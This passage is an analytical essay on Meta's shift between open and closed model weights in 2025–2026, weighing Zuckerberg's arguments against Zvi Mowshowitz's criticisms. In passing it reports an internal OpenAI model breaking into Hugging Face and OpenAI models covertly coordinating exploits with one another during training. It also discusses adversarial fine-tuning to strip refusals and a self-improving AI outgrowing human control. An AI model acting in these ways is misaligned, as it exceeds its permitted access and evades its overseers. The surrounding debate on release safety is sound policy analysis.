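Llama's record is better evidence on the commercial case for openness than anything Zuckerberg said. Llama hadn't become the industry standard he had hoped for. Siegler didn't think it was fair to blame openness for this, but he thought openness hadn't helped in the ways Meta had hoped. He also wrote that Meta had apparently asked partners to share the cost of Llama and none had agreed, because they could already use the model for free.

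### Supporters of open weights in August 2025

Siegler responded to the caveat with "Bye bye open source". He expected Meta to keep releasing some of its work, but not its cutting-edge models. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough* reported that Meta would no longer release its most advanced models to the public, though Zuckerberg hadn't said so.

Meta replied that it had never released everything, and the record supports this. Besides Zuckerberg's remarks to Patel, the company's submission to the US government had argued for a "spectrum of openness", in which developers decide how to release each model. But this doesn't really answer the complaint, because in July 2024 Meta gave away its flagship model and Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for the whole industry. People who built on Llama could reasonably expect Meta to release the next flagship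 too, even though it hadn't promised to.

The change was awkward inside Meta as well. Yann LeCun, one of its top AI executives, had said "the platform that will win will be the open one". Siegler noticed that LeCun kept reposting messages about open source on X, but stayed much closer to the company's position on Threads, Meta's own network.

Supporters lost less in practice than the farewells suggested. They still had every Llama model they had downloaded, and Chinese companies were releasing better ones. Willison (2025) counted six excellent open-weight language models in July from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-4.5, which it said could run on just eight of the H20 chips that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. In *10 August*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans judged Llama "too far behind" for people who need to run and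 customise their own models. But supporters lacked a rich American developer committed to releasing strong models.

OpenAI partly filled the gap on 5 August, six days after the memo, with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. These were its first open models since 2019, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has essentially none of Llama's restrictions. Willison reported in *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* that the larger model scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, against 83.3% for OpenAI's closed model o3. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Many users complained that the models knew very little outside science, mathematics and coding.

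OpenAI also gave an example of how a developer might be careful about open weights. It set an absolute limit at a level of capability it calls High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. To simulate an attacker, its staff trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of High in those fields. They also checked whether release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that Chinese models were already close. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz called this the right rule for a developer that must release weights. He had wanted this kind of test from Meta in July 2024, and he wrote that when Meta or DeepSeek release a model, they don't visibly ask these questions.

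He was uneasy about the comparison with existing models. If each developer allows itself to beat the best open model by three points on a test of dangerous biology, no single release looks significant, but ten releases raise the best score by 30 points. Only the absolute limit can stop this, and only if every developer has one.

Mowshowitz still thought OpenAI had made "a huge mistake" by releasing gpt-oss, and so had everyone who pushed for the release in the name of an "American tech stack" or American leadership in open models. This was his main criticism of the open-source camp that month, and he wrote that it held even ignoring the direct risk of misuse. He expected Chinese companies to distil gpt-oss, work out much of how OpenAI had trained it, and narrow the gap with American models. Zuckerberg had the same worry about Meta's competitors.

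Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cited, estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High risk, but thought that releasing it made people safer on balance. Mowshowitz raised a different counterargument, that nobody would build on the models if they weren't good enough. He replied that they might be very good where distillation is useful and poor elsewhere, in which case Chinese developers would benefit from models that few others wanted.

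## Meta's closed model and its return to open weights, 2026

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. In *Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta described it as a reasoning model that works with images and text and can coordinate several agents. Outside developers could use it only through a private API. Meta said it hoped to make later versions open.

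In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 with its first public interface, which let any developer pay to use a Muse model. The software engineer Addy Osmani called the pricing "a gift to developers". He found the decision to go closed understandable but hoped it was temporary. Mowshowitz gave the model one line in *AI #177 Part 1*: "It is not frontier, but it is progress for them."

In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that giving models away cost Meta less than it would cost OpenAI, because Meta didn't sell access to them. The public interface weakened that argument, because Meta now sold access and any weights it published could take customers from its own service.

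Zuckerberg wrote an article for the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July, and on 10 August he published a far longer essay, "The Future is for Everyone". The same day Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, about what a high-end gaming card has. Muse Glimmer has the same permissive Apache 2.0 licence as gpt-oss. Zuckerberg promised that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, "our latest foundation model", would follow soon. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, welcomed Muse Glimmer as "another win for American innovation" and said American leadership required both open and closed models.

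### The 2026 essay

In July 2025, Zuckerberg had treated releasing a powerful model as the risky choice, but in *The Future is for Everyone* he saw more risk in withholding one. He wrote that the most dangerous scenario for human control over AI would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves", even if they justified this as responsible.

Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and so couldn't be benevolent to everyone. He thinks a small group that controlled it would do no better. He therefore wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents aligned to their own goals. These agents would compete and check one another, as people and companies do in an economy. He also wants several leading labs whose models have different values.

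Zuckerberg applied this to computer security. He argued that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the flaws. Police forces and armies would keep an advantage over criminals because their greater computing power would let them get more out of the same models. Zuckerberg had made this balance-of-power argument in his 2024 letter, and the 2025 caveat had weakened it, but he now based his whole position on safety on it.

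Zuckerberg was much less definite about what distributing superintelligence involves. A company can offer a model in a free app, sell access to it, or publish the weights, and only publishing the weights takes control away from the company. Most of the essay is about apps and agents. On weights, he committed Meta to very little, writing that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". The word "some" leaves the company as free to choose as the caveat did. Selling access to a closed model also means that the lab is not keeping it for itself, so Meta could do everything the essay says without ever publishing the weights of its best model. Since 2025, Zuckerberg had changed his reasoning a great deal but his commitments much less.

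The main new safeguard is that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg's stated reason was that it wasn't in his own interest or the world's for any one person to decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He encouraged other labs to do something similar.

This goes further than the single sentence in the 2025 memo, and it applies to closed models as well as open ones. It is still a weak check, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who obstruct him. He also didn't name any capability that would stop a release, so the strictness of the review will depend on criteria that aren't in the essay. With open weights, the directors can only intervene before the release, because Meta can't recall weights once it has published them.

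Zuckerberg also proposed that labs give the government checkpoints of new models, which are copies saved partway through training. Officials could use these to find and patch holes in critical systems before the finished model came out. He accepted that the government might need "some period of advantage" with the most advanced systems, but he wanted public releases delayed as little as possible.

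### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz responded in *AI #181* on 13 August, telling readers several times to skip that section. He thought Zuckerberg still didn't mean superintelligence by the word. "Last time he meant it as smart glasses," he wrote, and now it apparently meant a good personal assistant. His central objection, which he had also raised against the memo, was that people who hand power to their AIs will beat those who don't. He also answered the essay's specific claims, and some of those answers are better than his tone suggests.

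Mowshowitz called the argument about diverse values a non sequitur. He argued that every way of running the world favours some things over others, and that a superintelligence would be clever enough to balance many cultures. His first point is right, and Zuckerberg's own plans illustrate it. Meta would offer everyone a free version and auction additional computing power, which would favour the aims of people with more money. His second point is less convincing, because being able to balance everyone's values doesn't give an AI a reason to do it, and somebody would have to decide what counts as balanced.

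On security, Mowshowitz pointed out that Zuckerberg wants defenders to have better models than attackers while also giving everyone the same models without restriction. The checkpoints are supposed to reconcile these aims by giving the government a head start. Mowshowitz thought it absurd to expect a few weeks to be enough. That might be enough time for a power company with a good security team and help from officials, but not for a small hospital that installs updates once a year.

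Zuckerberg had argued for open models by citing a recent incident in which an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, and Hugging Face used open models to patch the holes. Mowshowitz replied that Hugging Face had needed them only because it refused, on principle, to join the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give trusted defenders access to stronger closed models. That is a fair answer about Hugging Face, but it requires every defender to get approval from a rival or supplier, which is the kind of dependence Zuckerberg objects to. The incident also counts against the view that closed weights are enough, since the model that broke in had never been released.

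The exchange about biological weapons matters most for open weights. Zuckerberg wrote that there was little precedent for judging how likely an attack was, and that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely done so. He wanted labs to keep reducing the risk in their models and governments to control physical materials, and said he would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Mowshowitz read this as waiting until people get hurt, and called it "the classic argument that because we can't quantify the risk, we can ignore it".

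"Ignore" is too strong, given the measures Zuckerberg supports. But his plan to wait and adjust works only if Meta can still adjust, which it can't do for weights it has already published. Mowshowitz didn't spell this out in August, but it follows from what he had been writing about irreversible release since 2024.

Zuckerberg also argued that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign labs get ahead. Mowshowitz answered that the American lead was much longer than a month, and that a lab doesn't stop developing while it waits to release. He seems right about capability, because a company's researchers can use the unreleased model in the meantime. But the company loses customers during the delay, and foreign companies have time to win them.

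Zuckerberg wanted American rules to protect distillation, on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". Mowshowitz scornfully took this as a demand that Meta and Chinese companies be allowed to catch up by copying OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg appears to have been less comfortable with competitors learning from Meta, since in July 2025 he had worried that its models might help them.

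Mowshowitz was least fair to Zuckerberg about existential risk. He wrote that Zuckerberg didn't mean actual existential risk, because the "most dangerous scenario" in that part of the essay is labs hoarding models. But Zuckerberg did write that AI might gain enough control to put humanity in peril. He wrote that an AI that improved itself could find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, and might then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to give self-improving AI what it needs to stay competitive and still devote the significant majority of that capacity to people's own goals.

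Zuckerberg's figure shows why a majority of the world's computing power isn't enough. If a self-improving AI runs on 5% of that power and uses it 100 times as efficiently, it has the equivalent of 500 units against 95 for everyone else. It would pull ahead with anything over about 1%. The balance would hold only if labs passed each improvement on to everyone's agents almost as soon as the AI found it. Billions of people would then be relying on designs by an AI that, as Zuckerberg says, is "directing and advancing its own goals". Mowshowitz didn't make this calculation, but he doubted that "keeping pace" means anything once AI improves itself that quickly, and he noted that Meta wasn't keeping pace at the time.

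Mowshowitz gave too little attention to Zuckerberg's argument that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks unless it is aligned with them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, developers will have solved alignment. But people adopt products that are useful most of the time. Elsewhere in the same issue, writing about OpenAI's model Astra, Mowshowitz observed that people have a long history of "using the obviously misaligned model in risky ways if it writes better code". He also reported that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models coordinated exploits with one another on message boards. If agents can do that unnoticed inside the company that built them, a billion satisfied users would be weak evidence that the agents are aligned.

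Mowshowitz did agree with Zuckerberg about chip export controls and faster drug approval. He also called sharing checkpoints "a very good idea", though for a different reason than Zuckerberg's. He thought it would let the government test a model early and shut down its development if necessary. Oddly, he didn't mention the board's new role, which is the closest thing in the essay to what he had been asking Meta for since 2024.

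### Concentrated or distributed control

Zuckerberg presents the choice as one between personal agents for everyone and extreme concentration of power. Mowshowitz doesn't think either is safe. In *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution interview published shortly before the essay, he weighs the dangers of a world with one dominant AI against those of a world with many, and discusses the need to slow frontier development. Slowing it would allow more time under either arrangement, but it wouldn't settle who should be in charge at the end. *AI #181* doesn't answer that question either, so it offers little reassurance to readers who share Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power.

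For now, Mowshowitz prefers that a few American companies stay well ahead with closed models. Mowshowitz (2026) gave a reason in *AI #197* on 3 December, after the US government and eight large technology companies had urged everyone to replace their encryption quickly because of recent advances. He wrote that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, and that some of the consequences might be terrifying, especially if American companies' closed models weren't far ahead of the rest. If the first AI able to break a common form of encryption is kept on its developer's servers, the developer can warn people before others catch up, whereas publishing the weights would give attackers the ability at the same time as everyone else. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, since he would let the government have the most advanced systems first.

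### The October releases

In October, Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark 1.2, but it released a better model first. On 12 October it introduced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models". Developers can get Muse Wonder through Meta's programming interface, and subscribers to its coding tool, Muse Code, can also use the Full version. Bell's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* (2026) reported the company's view of its position after the release.

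Three days later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model under a new name. It has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces.

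That design lets the model run on desktop computers. Meta recommends two Apple Mac Studios, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. Stored at one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 816 gigabytes, so it fits, and the machines read only about 42 gigabytes per token. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had told investors that some models were becoming too big for most other people to use. The two computers are still expensive, but a small company could buy them, and anyone else can pay one of several hosting firms.

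Meta gave this version extra safety training, tested it under the company's own framework for severe risks, and reported that it met the thresholds for release. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks the safety training lowered the model's score by about one point on a widely used index of AI ability. In 2024, Mowshowitz wanted to know how dangerous a Meta model was after someone deliberately removed its safeguards. Meta reported "strong safeguards" in its announcement but didn't mention such a test, and it had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights. Meta also supplied tools for further training, which developers need to adapt the model but an attacker can use to train away its refusals.

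The licence is much stricter than Muse Glimmer's. According to Lambert, products built on the model must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of permitted uses. A company that makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy it. The conditions also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on that output. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had defended the right to learn from anything you can observe. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but he thinks complicated licences are a needless risk for a company trying to win developers back.

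He was otherwise enthusiastic. He wrote that the best American open models had been largely irrelevant to anyone who needed top performance, and were now "behind but relevant". Many businesses want to own the AI they depend on, and Muse Spark Open is good enough for a lot of them.

### Did Meta open its weights because it was behind?

In the model news of *AI #181*, Mowshowitz had interpreted the August releases "in large part as an admission that Meta's new models are not frontier". If the models became competitive and stayed open, he would deal with that then.

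The events of October fit this reading well. Lambert places Muse Wonder, which Meta kept closed, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. He places Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released, behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open models that had been out for about two and three months.

Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's latest foundation model when Zuckerberg promised the weights on 10 August. Meta released them 66 days later, after it had already moved on to Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg had written in the essay that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and the delay gave Meta an advantage of about that length, whether or not Meta planned it.

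Still, an open release doesn't prove that a model is weak, because a company near the frontier can also publish its weights. In the same issue, Mowshowitz wrote that Kimi K3's benchmark scores were good enough that frontier performance couldn't be ruled out. Its developer, Moonshot, released the weights under terms that require large businesses to pay. Meta's decision to close the model it considered competitive does support Mowshowitz's reading of the company.

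Competition with Chinese open models is a better explanation than being behind for why Meta would publish anything, since Meta could have just sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 cheaply. Zuckerberg wrote that open models would make up a large share of the world's AI use, and that the United States and its allies had to lead in them. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that are better than any Western one except Muse Spark Open and Beam, which is from the American company Reflection. He has also found that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, so Meta had a good chance of winning developers even with a model that didn't lead the field.

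The two explanations are compatible. Meta had less to lose by opening a model that was behind, and Chinese competition gave it a reason to do so. But they would imply different decisions if a Chinese company published a model as good as Muse Wonder while Muse Wonder was still Meta's best. Meta would then have a strong reason to publish Muse Wonder if it were mainly worried about Chinese open models, but it would wait if it opened only models it had surpassed.

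Mowshowitz's decision to put off the question makes sense if a model's danger depends on how it ranks against other models. But in July he had also maintained that open models are unsafe above some absolute level of capability. A model can fall behind the frontier and still be above that level, particularly when the frontier is moving this fast. The better reason not to worry about Muse Spark Open is that stronger open models were already available, though he had been uneasy when OpenAI used the same reasoning for gpt-oss.
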